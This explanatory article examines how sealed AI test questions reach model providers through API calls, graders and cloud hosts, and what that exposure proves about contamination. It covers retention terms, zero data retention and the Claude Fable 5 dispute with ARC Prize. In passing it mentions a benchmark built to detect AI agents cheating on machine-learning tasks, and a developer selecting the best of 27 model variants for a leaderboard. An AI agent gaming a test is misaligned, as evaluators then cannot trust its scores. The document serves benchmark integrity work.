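# Sealed AI test sets after the model's provider has received the questions: what the exposure proves and how evaluators should respond

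## What a sealed test is and why testing a hosted model exposes it

A sealed holdout is a set of test questions that its owners keep unpublished so that they can score AI models on questions the models were not trained on. Research groups, companies and government institutes write these sets to measure how well a model does mathematics, writes code or handles dangerous requests. If a model has been trained on a question, it may repeat a memorized answer, and a high score is then poor evidence of skill.

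Many of the most capable models run only on computers that their makers own or rent, so anyone who wants to test one has to send the questions to the company that runs it, called the provider. Provider exposure means that the provider's systems have received a test question, whatever happened to the question afterwards. Exposure does not by itself mean that the provider cheated or that a model learned from the question. But one round of testing can spoil the next, because the evaluator usually wants to reuse the questions on the provider's next model.

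### From the train-test split to secret question sets

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having a person write its rules. A program flexible enough to fit its examples well can also memorize them. A spam filter, for example, might label every email in its training data correctly but mislabel the next one it receives. Researchers therefore use a train-test split, in which they train the program on some of the examples and score it on the rest, called the test set or holdout. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that this method assumes the training and test sets are independent draws from the same distribution. Under that assumption, any pattern that held in training also appears in the test set, and the test score is a reasonable estimate of how the program will do on new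 data of that kind.

According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles as early as 1959, in a doctoral thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed his data to other researchers. From the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, made the idea routine. Competing teams got public training data and sent their finished programs to a neutral referee, who ran them on test data that no team had seen and reported the scores.

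Statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, as Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but researchers later put them on the internet for anyone to download. This did less damage than the theory would suggest. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, where teams could check their results repeatedly against one holdout set, while a second test set, used once, decided the final ranking. Sculley and colleagues report with some surprise that the first ranking was a very good guide to the second. This is probably partly because contestants' programs learned from a known training set. The holdout could influence a team's choices, but the programs were not trained on it.

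Large language models removed that safeguard because they train on so much web text that an evaluator no longer knows what a model has seen. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early warning from 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle found that every major language model they tried had detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets. This problem is called contamination, meaning any prior contact with test material that can change a score without changing the ability being measured.

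Evaluators have therefore gone back to keeping questions private. Several well-known tests, including FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, now leave some or all of their questions unpublished. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists private questions or answers as a way to reduce the risk of contamination. It is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union. The guidance also applies the traditional split between training and test data to evaluators, who should adjust their prompts and settings on one portion of the questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and report results only on a separate portion that they did not look at while adjusting.

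### Private content, public design

A test can be secret in some respects and open in others. Truong and colleagues make this division between the content and the design of a benchmark, which is a standard test for comparing models. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the marks for individual answers into a total. The design consists of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

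They want the content private and the design public, and their precedent is the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. The College Board keeps its live questions secret but publishes the specifications, along with studies of how well scores predict university grades. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, publishes nearly everything, so anyone can check it or train on it. SEAL, a set of rankings from the data company Scale AI, hides the questions and gives only broad categories for much of the design. Outsiders cannot rerun those tests and must trust that no model had been exposed to the questions beforehand. That is harder to trust because Scale AI also sells training data to model developers.

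An ordinary test run on a hosted model discloses the questions to the provider, but the answer key and scoring rules can stay on the evaluator's computer.

### How a model learns, and when it does not

A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and the developer corrects the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Post-training then adjusts the weights further using smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as sample conversations, people's ratings of answers, and problems with checkable solutions. A model snapshot is the fixed version of the weights that exists when training stops. Companies often release new snapshots, sometimes under nearly the same name.

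Inference uses a finished snapshot of a model to produce an answer and does not change the weights. If an evaluator asks the same test question in a new conversation, the model starts from the same weights as before. The question can affect the weights only if its text, or text derived from it, enters the data for a later round of pretraining or post-training, a step called training ingestion. This would happen after the test, in the provider's data pipeline, which the evaluator cannot see.

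### The path of one question

Suppose an evaluator keeps a chemistry question in a file next to its correct answer. A script on the evaluator's computer reads the question, adds some instructions and the name of the model, and sends the request to the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets other people's programs send requests to the company's servers. Encryption protects the request from eavesdroppers on the way, but the server ordinarily has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The provider then has the question "in plain text" (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). The server runs the text through the model's weights and sends back an answer, which the script marks against the correct answer in the file.

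The provider's server can also log the question and the model's answer, and the contract determines what the provider is allowed to keep and for how long. Such a log would not contain the evaluator's answer key. But evaluators often use a second language model to mark free-form answers, and if that model is also hosted, its provider may receive the marking guide along with the question.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to begin with small trial runs to catch bugs, and to run each question several times to average out chance variation. A provider may therefore receive the same question a dozen times before anyone publishes a score.

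### Bringing the model to the questions

An evaluator who has the model's weights can test it without exposing the questions to the provider. Some developers publish their weights, so an evaluator can download them, disconnect the computer from the network and run the test there, and the questions never leave that computer.

Whoever runs the machine receives the questions, so a model's public weights don't by themselves keep a test sealed. The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that maintains the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. Its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, provides for testing an open model through a commercial host when the model's creator offers no API. The host then receives the puzzles, even if the creator never does.

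A few institutions still use DARPA's arrangement, in which developers send their program to the evaluator. Kaggle can run contestants' models on an isolated machine without network access. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme in which developers submit their models and the agency tests them on unreleased data in its own closed environment. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model (NIST, 2026).

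Owners of the leading commercial models seldom agree to hand over the weights, because anyone who copied them would have the product. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a growing number of statements also call for keeping weights secure for national security reasons. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, know of no outside evaluator who has been given an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that either the evaluator must give up the questions or the provider must give up the weights. Their alternative, which is still being piloted, uses a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

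### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

Truong and colleagues conclude that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT. A human candidate has a limited memory and is unlikely to carry much of the exam out of the room. Testing a hosted model requires sending it the full text of the test with every call, and each call gives somebody an opportunity to log the text, store it or let it slip into training data.

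The comparison is a little generous to people, since the College Board has to enforce rules against disclosing questions. It also blurs who remembers the questions. Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so they retain nothing from the test. A closer comparison would be a candidate who leaves with no memory of the exam, while the school that will teach next year's class receives a clean copy of it. The school may shred its copy, but the examiner isn't there to see whether it does.

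### Blind to whom, and when

A blind test is one in which neither the model nor the people who build it had access to the questions beforehand. The builders belong in the definition because they can use a test without ever training on it. Knowing the questions, they could collect training material on the same topics, or try several versions and release whichever scores best. Something like the second has reportedly happened without any secret questions being involved: Truong and colleagues relate that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous models, and published only the strongest. ("Double-blind", in the Google pilot, has a different meaning: the evaluator cannot see the weights and the provider cannot see the questions.)

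Whether a test is blind in this sense depends on the questions, the model system and the date. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 sealed questions to company A in March to test a snapshot that A finished in January. That test is blind. In September, A releases a newly trained model. The evaluator can no longer assume the test is blind for A's new model, because A's servers received the questions before its training ended. Nothing has changed for company B, which never received the questions, unless the text has spread from A. The same is true of a model that the evaluator downloads and runs offline.

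The January snapshot's weights cannot have absorbed the questions, however often the evaluator repeats the test. But by September, A may have connected the same snapshot to a search engine or a store of past conversations, so the pair has to include the whole system and a date.

Sculley and colleagues come close to this view when they write that a problem loses its value "for that subject" once the subject knows the answer. In practice, though, they would apply a much blunter rule and count a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it "over the wire". That is a defensible default for a cautious evaluator, since nobody outside a company can see where a question goes next. But it is also wasteful, because a single request to one provider rules out the questions for every model.

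In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale AI made a model eligible by default only the first time its developer had any model prompted with the questions. A later model from the same developer could appear in exceptional cases, greyed out and with a note about the risk. Models from developers who had not yet received the questions could still be tested on them.

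The ARC Prize Foundation sorts its puzzles by degree of exposure. Public tasks are open to everyone, and very few trusted parties can access the fully private set. The foundation calls the set in between "Semi-Private" because it sends those tasks to outside companies' APIs. In ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 edition of the test, this set has 120 tasks, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that they carry some risk of leakage. The puzzles given to OpenAI's o3 model came from the semi-private set, so the fully private set remained unexposed to OpenAI, but o3 was not measured on it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this choice to the difficulty of keeping questions secret from a company that runs its own API.

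To keep track of pairs, an evaluator must know which snapshot answered, but a provider can change the model behind an API without the evaluator noticing. The International Network tells evaluators to record the model version and the provider with every run. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the provider could make this easy by giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would distinguish snapshots without disclosing anything about how the company built them.

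## How test questions reach providers and what providers may keep

A company may apply different rules to a question typed into its chat website and the same question sent through its API. So to work out what a provider could have done with a test, an evaluator needs to know how the test was sent as well as who received it. Many researchers seem not to have considered this in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

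### What researchers typed into ChatGPT

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much test material researchers had given OpenAI. They searched publication databases and conference proceedings for papers from late November 2022 to early October 2023 that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. They found 255 papers and judged 212 relevant, excluding opinion pieces and papers with no real evaluation. For each relevant paper, they recorded whether the researchers used the website or the API, which datasets they sent, and how many examples.

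Under its policy at the time, OpenAI reserved the right to train on content from its services for individuals, such as ChatGPT, but not on content sent through the API or its business products. Balloccu and colleagues therefore counted only what researchers sent through the ChatGPT website. Researchers had used the website in 90 of the 212 papers, about 42 per cent, and had sent it roughly 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets. Users could already opt out of training, but the team found no evidence that any of these researchers had done so.

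The figure of 4.7 million is a rough estimate. When a paper did not mention sampling, the team assumed that its authors had sent the whole dataset. This was plausible because unofficial programs such as revChatGPT could feed questions to the website automatically, and many of the papers mentioned using one. Other factors pushed the estimate down. Where several papers used the same dataset, the team counted only the largest batch. The team also could not see the trial prompts that researchers typed in before the main experiment.

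About 94 per cent of the examples came from datasets that the team did not split into training and test questions. Another 5.6 per cent, or roughly 260,000 examples, came from portions labelled as test data or as development data, which researchers use to adjust their settings. The unsplit datasets presumably contained many more test questions, but the survey includes no count of them.

Balloccu and colleagues call all this material "leaked", meaning that the terms allowed OpenAI to train on it. They could not see the training data and did not show that OpenAI had trained on any of the material. Many of the datasets were also public, and the team looked up their sizes mainly on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models. A later ChatGPT model could have been trained on the same questions from the web even if no researcher had sent them to OpenAI.

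They argue convincingly that a provider would struggle to keep such material out of its training data even if it wanted to. Researchers surround a test question with instructions, shorten it, or alter it to see whether the model fails. A filter that looks for the exact text of a known benchmark will miss many of these versions. The problem is worse for a sealed holdout, because the provider has no reference copy to search for and the evaluator can hardly send one.

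Use of the website fell quickly after OpenAI opened the ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023, though some researchers kept using the website until September, often because it was free. The survey is now dated and covers only one company and less than a year of research, so it can't be used to estimate how many test questions reach providers today. But researchers can still make the same mistake with any consumer app, and those who use only the API can make several others.

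### Graders, filters and middlemen

Some of the other routes disclose more than the test run does. Balloccu and colleagues found that researchers on several papers had sent ChatGPT the correct answers as well as the questions, which the team considers the worst possible kind of leak. Some put solved examples in the prompt to show the model what they wanted, and others asked ChatGPT to mark an answer against the reference answer.

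An evaluator who uses a second company's model to mark answers can easily overlook that this company also receives the test. Suppose the evaluator tests a Google model and has an OpenAI model do the marking. Google receives only the questions, but OpenAI receives the questions, the answer key and the Google model's attempts, even though no OpenAI model appears in the published results. If the evaluator's records list only the models it tested, they will omit the company that received the most information about the test.

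Questions can also reach providers before the test exists. "Humanity's Last Exam", a 2025 paper, presents a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. To make sure the questions were hard, the submission system first put each proposed question to several commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and passed it on to human reviewers only if the models did badly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through this step. This was a sensible way to remove easy questions, but it meant that three providers received the questions before anyone ran the finished test, presumably including those later held back as a private set. The exposure is greater when an evaluator has a hosted model draft questions, because the provider's server then produces the question and often the answer too.

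Cloud companies sell access to other companies' models, so the company that handles a test question may not be the model's developer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists which company is the "data processor", the one that handles the customer's data, for each way of reaching its Claude models. Anthropic is the processor for its own API, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Claude in Microsoft Foundry, and a version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. Amazon is the processor for Amazon Bedrock, and Google is the processor for the version on Google Cloud that Google manages. A test question sent to Claude on Amazon's cloud is therefore handled by either Anthropic or Amazon, depending on the service used. A reseller that forwards requests to one of these hosts may also keep its own logs under its own contract.

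Questions also reach providers when people paste in one or two by hand to see what happens. They may use a consumer app, whose terms restrict the provider least, or the web console that developers use to manage their accounts. Anthropic's agreements not to store data don't cover anything done in its console, including the "playground" for trying out prompts. An organisation could negotiate a strict contract for its official test runs but still send questions without that protection during the pilot, when someone is checking the wording.

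A model with web search may put part of a test question into a search query, which can expose the text beyond the model's provider. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps web search off in its tests for this reason.

### Keeping, reading and training

A provider that has received a question can save the text, let its staff read it, or train a model on it. A promise about one of these doesn't necessarily cover the other two. A provider that promises not to train on customer data may still keep it for years, and one that deletes everything after a month could have used it before then.

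Only training can put a question into a later model's weights. Storage matters mostly because it keeps training possible. A company can't train on text it has deleted, but while the text exists, the company may change its policy, an engineer may copy the wrong folder into a training set, or someone may steal it. Staff access is a separate worry, because people who have read the questions can spoil a blind test without training a model on them.

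Consumer apps are unsuitable for sealed questions because all three of the largest American providers have given themselves some right to train on conversations. OpenAI's terms in 2025 let it train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, much as they did when Balloccu and colleagues conducted their survey. In 2025, Google warned in its privacy notice for the Gemini app that human reviewers might read conversations and that it could keep the reviewed ones for up to three years. Anthropic began asking consumer users in autumn 2025 whether it could train on their chats, which it would keep for up to five years if they agreed.

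The terms for developers restrict providers more. In 2025 OpenAI did not train on API traffic by default, but kept most of it for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers could apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. Google could use prompts from the free tier of its Gemini API to improve its products, and human reviewers could read them. It ruled out using paying customers' prompts this way, but kept logs for a limited time to detect abuse. The free-tier terms are awkward for academic evaluators, who are the most likely both to use a free tier and to write new tests.

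Anthropic promises API customers that it will never train on the data it keeps without their "express permission". Unless an organisation has a special arrangement, Anthropic keeps its data for 30 days, which the console calls standard retention. Some customers do give this kind of permission. In 2025, OpenAI offered free daily API use to some organisations that agreed to share their traffic, which is tempting for a small research group running thousands of test questions.

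### What zero data retention leaves out

Evaluators with valuable test sets usually ask for zero data retention (ZDR). This goes further than a promise not to train on the questions, because the provider doesn't keep a copy of them. But ZDR only limits what happens after the provider receives the questions, and it has more exceptions than the name suggests. Anthropic publishes the exceptions to its own ZDR in unusual detail.

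Under Anthropic's version, the company does not store prompts or responses "at rest" (in lasting storage) after it returns the answer. Anthropic switches this on separately for each organisation, so if a research institute opens a second organisation under the same account for a new project, that project starts without it.

Several API features fall outside the arrangement because they can't work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs (many requests submitted at once, with the answers collected later) for 29 days, uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. An evaluator might well use these features, since a test run is a natural batch job and many tests of programming skill require the model to run code. If a customer with ordinary ZDR uses one of them, the request goes through without an error message, and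 Anthropic stores the data under that feature's own rules.

Answer formats leave a smaller gap in zero data retention (ZDR). A developer can make Claude reply in a fixed structure by sending a schema, which describes the fields and the values they may take. Anthropic caches the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, even under ZDR. If an evaluator lists the options of a multiple-choice question in the schema, those options stay on the server after the question is gone.

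The largest exception is for safety. An earlier version of Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a conversation, even if the contract provides for zero data retention. Anthropic may also keep data where the law requires it.

This exception probably hardly matters for a set of abstract puzzles, but it could cover most of the questions in a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a computer. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. This gives an idea of how often such questions set off Anthropic's filters. Anthropic does not explain whether the filter that blocks a question also marks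 it for longer storage. If it does, ZDR gives the least protection to the test sets that would do the most harm if they leaked.

### The order to keep OpenAI's logs

Courts can override a deletion promise too. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted the logs as evidence. The order suspended the usual 30-day deletion for ChatGPT's consumer versions and ordinary API traffic, and covered even chats that users had deleted.

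OpenAI said the order did not cover API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), or the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities. It also said it kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Its duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep data it had preserved since the spring.

An evaluator who ran a sealed test through the ordinary API in June 2025 therefore could not count on the questions being deleted by the end of July. The order gave OpenAI no new right to train on them, so it is weak evidence that a later model was trained on the test. But it does show that "deleted after 30 days" is a company's intention, which a third party's lawsuit can override. In November 2025 the judge also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, so people outside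 the provider may read stored text too.

OpenAI had no stored copies of prompts to preserve for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). This is probably the best practical argument for ZDR, and it helps explain why one evaluator reacted so strongly when Anthropic stopped offering it for its best models.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners only and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to the public. Anthropic classed both as "Covered Models", its term for models capable enough to need special precautions. The first version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* ruled out ZDR for these models wherever customers could use them, and Anthropic would keep every prompt and output for at least 30 days.

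Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company has to keep requests for a while because it can detect some misuse only by looking at many requests together. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, or spread a hacking campaign over many conversations.

According to the same document, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. If the automated systems flag one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

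Anthropic also committed not to use the data "to train new Claude models, or for any non-safety-related purpose", as quoted by a commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. The wording appears to leave room for training safety filters on the data, but that would matter much less to an evaluator than training a new Claude, because such a filter doesn't answer test questions. Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days in "almost all cases", and the commenter took "almost" to mean that the company could keep the data for as long as it liked. That seems too harsh, because Anthropic named the exceptions, though the rule itself sets no fixed end date for them.

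The change made no difference to most customers, because Anthropic already stored the conversations of consumers and of businesses on standard terms. It affected only organisations that had negotiated ZDR. This put ARC Prize in a difficult position, because it requires ZDR from every provider whose models it tests.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 but said it would post results if it could get them without handing over the questions. The article calls these questions a "private test set", but they were the semi-private ones. Some other evaluators also withheld their unpublished prompts.

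Other evaluators went ahead with testing. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had tested Fable 5 before its release, and Vals AI published scores on public and proprietary tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran the mathematics test FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported a score of 88 per cent on the hardest tier but did not mention what Epoch AI had agreed with Anthropic about the data. These evaluators may have had special terms, or they may have thought that 30 days of storage, with a promise not to train on the data, was an acceptable risk. That view is not unreasonable, particularly for a test that other providers have already received.

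ARC Prize objected to the terms, not to the company. The 30-day rule did not cover Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize tested that model as soon as Anthropic released it in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a score of 90.4 per cent on the semi-private questions of ARC-AGI-2.

The 30-day rule applied to Fable 5 on every platform, so using the model through a cloud company was not an obvious way to avoid it. Anthropic writes that data stored on Amazon Bedrock stays with Amazon. But before Bedrock customers could use Fable 5, AWS required them to choose a setting called "provider_data_share", which instructed AWS to keep data and share it with the model's maker as the maker requires. The two accounts may be compatible if Amazon stores everything and passes on only what Anthropic asks for. An evaluator should still count both companies as having received the questions.

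### The September compromise

Businesses also disliked the rule, and they had more leverage than evaluators. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the rule "a big unforced error", given that OpenAI and other rivals had kept ZDR. It quoted Aaron Levie, head of the file-storage company Box, who had guessed that Anthropic would see the effect in its revenue and change the policy. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which lets it monitor its frontier models for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

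Anthropic responded on 1 September 2026, alongside the release of Claude Fable 5.1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement (EFS) that lets customers keep the records needed for monitoring in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on biological weapons or stolen passwords. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the material. Anthropic also repeated in the announcement that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never would.

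Anthropic claimed that EFS gives customers complete privacy, "the same as a zero data retention policy", and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the claim in similar terms. The Stack, however, pointed out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

For an evaluator, the claim is largely fair about storage, since the evaluator already has the questions and another copy in its own cloud account discloses nothing. It is less so about access. Under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic's systems process a prompt once and then discard it unless they flag it, while under EFS they can return to it for as long as it stays in the window. EFS customers also choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys, and review without Anthropic staff. An evaluator who enrolled without choosing the storage option would presumably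 leave the logs with Anthropic.

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers plain ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was. A later version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the offer to Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. That version limits the offer to customers' "own internal business applications", makes it temporary and allows Anthropic to change or withdraw it. It is unclear whether running a public leaderboard counts as an internal business application. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking, healthcare, law and the public sector, but does not mention organisations that test AI models.

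By late 2026, then, a question sent to Fable 5 could end up in several different places depending on the route and the contract:

| Route | Who holds the text after the answer | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API, standard terms | Anthropic | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required |
| Anthropic's API, temporary ZDR | Nobody, unless flagged or legally required | Up to two years if flagged |
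| Anthropic's API, EFS with customer storage | The customer, in its own cloud account | Under the customer's own retention policy |
| Amazon Bedrock, under the June rule | Amazon, with consent to share with Anthropic | 30 days, or longer if flagged or legally required |

### When ARC Prize tested Fable after all

ARC Prize did eventually test these models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists three of them:

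| Model | Listed date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 98.5% | 89.2% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 97.5% | 90.0% | none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

The date beside Fable 5 is the model's release date. It can't be the test date, because ARC Prize was refusing to test the model in June. A reader who didn't know about the refusal would think that ARC Prize had tested Fable 5 on the day of its release, under the 30-day rule.

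The test must have taken place by 21 October, because AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026), a price-comparison page updated that day, shows the score of 98.5 per cent. It is harder to say how soon after June it could have happened. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Fable 5 had an ARC-AGI-3 score by July, but it probably does not refer to a verified result. The article gives the previous record as 7.8 per cent, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize's own table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.

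ARC Prize has not published the terms of the test alongside the scores, so they have to be inferred. Its testing policy, in a version that mentions OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026, still requires a ZDR agreement with every provider. If ARC Prize followed that policy, it had some form of ZDR for the Fable models. EFS probably did not cover the Fable 5 test, because Anthropic's API documentation still listed only ordinary ZDR and a separate arrangement for health data after Fable 5.2 came out in November, weeks after the Fable 5 score was published. The remaining possibilities are the stopgap that Anthropic announced in September or an individual exception, since Anthropic allows ZDR on these models where it has "expressly authorized" it.

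The September offer is the most likely explanation because it fits the dates and removes ARC Prize's objection. It would also mean that Anthropic received the semi-private questions under much the same conditions as other providers and did not keep them for 30 days. But this is a guess about a private contract, which only people at ARC Prize and Anthropic could confirm. ARC Prize could settle this by adding the test date and data terms to each row of its table.

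## What exposure proves by itself

ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles have now passed through Anthropic's servers, under terms outsiders don't know. Much more has to happen before receiving the questions can change a score, so receipt alone would not show that Anthropic trained a later Claude model on them. Some readers will still draw that conclusion if the model scores higher on the same puzzles.

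### From receipt to a changed score

For an earlier test to raise a later model's score through training, the provider must receive a question and store it. A person or program must then select it for the next training set. The model must learn something from it, which is far from certain when the question is one short text in an enormous collection. Finally, what the model learned must change its answer from wrong to right when the evaluator asks the question again.

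Exposure proves only that the provider received the question. The chances in this table are invented to show the arithmetic, and each one assumes that the step before it has happened:

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The provider receives the question | 100% | 100% |
| The provider stores it | 80% | 80% |
| It enters a later training set | 5% | 4% |
| The model learns from it | 50% | 2% |
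| The learning turns a wrong answer into a right one | 60% | 1.2% |

Suppose the test has 200 questions, and the later model would answer 80 of them correctly through skill alone. Exposure gives each of the other 120 a 1.2 per cent chance of changing from wrong to right. On average, this adds 1.4 correct answers, or 0.7 of a percentage point, which an evaluator might reasonably ignore.

The average is misleading, though, because the evaluator usually sends all the questions in one run, from one account and under one contract, so they end up in the same log. Whoever builds the training set either includes that whole log or leaves it out. With the invented numbers, there is a 96 per cent chance that the log is left out and the score doesn't change, and a 4 per cent chance that it is included and the model gains about 36 correct answers, scoring 58 per cent instead of 40. Nobody would see a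 rise of 0.7 points. If the risk were independent for each question, there would be about a three-in-four chance of at least one changed answer and practically no chance of ten.

The questions in a test set share the risk only partly. A model may learn one question and not its neighbour, and a company that picks conversations at random for human raters would take a few questions and leave the rest. An evaluator who tried some questions in a web console and then ran the full test under zero data retention has created two logs with different risks. Still, firm evidence that one question entered a training set should make an evaluator suspicious of the rest of the batch, and making the batch larger doesn't dilute the risk.

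### Four claims that people run together

People who say a test has "leaked" to a provider may mean that the questions entered its training data, that a model memorised them, that a model can look them up during the test, or that the product remembers them from an earlier conversation. Exposure alone doesn't prove any of these claims, though any or all of them could be true.

Exposed questions become training data only if the provider keeps the text and trains on it. The direct evidence would be in the provider's training data, and developers do search their data for test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with much the same meaning. This check required the text of the test questions, though not the reference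 answers, so a provider can't easily run it for a sealed test.

A search that finds nothing is reassuring but not conclusive. It can miss reworded questions, and *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, points out that it can also miss datasets derived from the benchmark. A provider's internal record of which logs went into which training set would be better evidence, if the evaluator could see it.

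The log of an ordinary test run contains no answer key, but Balloccu and colleagues argue that a model can still benefit from training on the log. They cite a 2023 study by Shi and Lipani, who trained models on text from the relevant field combined with instructions and found that performance improved even without the correct answers. They also cite work from the same year in which ChatGPT, after updates, improved on a benchmark it had already received. That improvement could have come from training on the benchmark questions or from the model getting better in general.

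Memorisation requires more than training ingestion, because the model must have stored a specific question or answer. Proof of memorisation is therefore also proof of training ingestion. The best evidence of memorisation is that the model can produce text it could hardly have guessed. A failed attempt to extract the text proves much less. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some companies filter out answers that overlap heavily with training data, and that training can help a model on a test without leaving a copy it can recite, so a model may have trained on the test without memorising any of it.

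Retrieval requires that the model have a search tool from the evaluator and that the question or its answer be somewhere the model can search during the test. It doesn't involve the weights. A copy in the provider's private logs doesn't meet the second condition. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls this problem "search-time contamination" and treats it separately from contamination in training. A record of the model's searches can provide evidence of retrieval if it shows the model opening a page that contains the question. If the model had no access to outside material, the claim that it retrieved the question or answer is false.

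Cross-session memory requires a feature that saves text from one conversation and inserts it into another, and the evaluator must have run both tests through an account with that feature on. Memory is a more plausible explanation when someone typed the questions into a consumer app, because an ordinary API script sends the model only the text that the evaluator puts in the request. The evidence for memory would be good if the model did better in the old account than in a new one and lost the advantage when the evaluator switched the feature off.

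Scores alone may show that something is wrong without showing which claim is true. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, illustrates this. Its developers published 30 per cent of their cases, kept the rest private, and then deliberately built two contaminated systems. They pasted the published cases and the experts' recommendations into the prompt of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and they trained a small open model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, for four passes on 330 examples from the published cases. Both systems were nearly perfect on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

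None of the models under evaluation showed that pattern, which is good evidence that none was contaminated as heavily as the two systems built for the purpose. If one had shown it, evaluators could not have told from the gap whether the answers were in its weights or in its prompt. The two purpose-built systems also had the experts' recommendations, which a provider does not normally receive in a test run, so contamination from the questions alone might leave a much smaller gap.

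### Weights that predate the test

Evaluators can sometimes rule out that a model was trained on the test questions or memorised them, even without seeing the provider's data. If the provider fixed the model's weights before anyone outside the evaluator's team received the questions, the weights cannot contain them.

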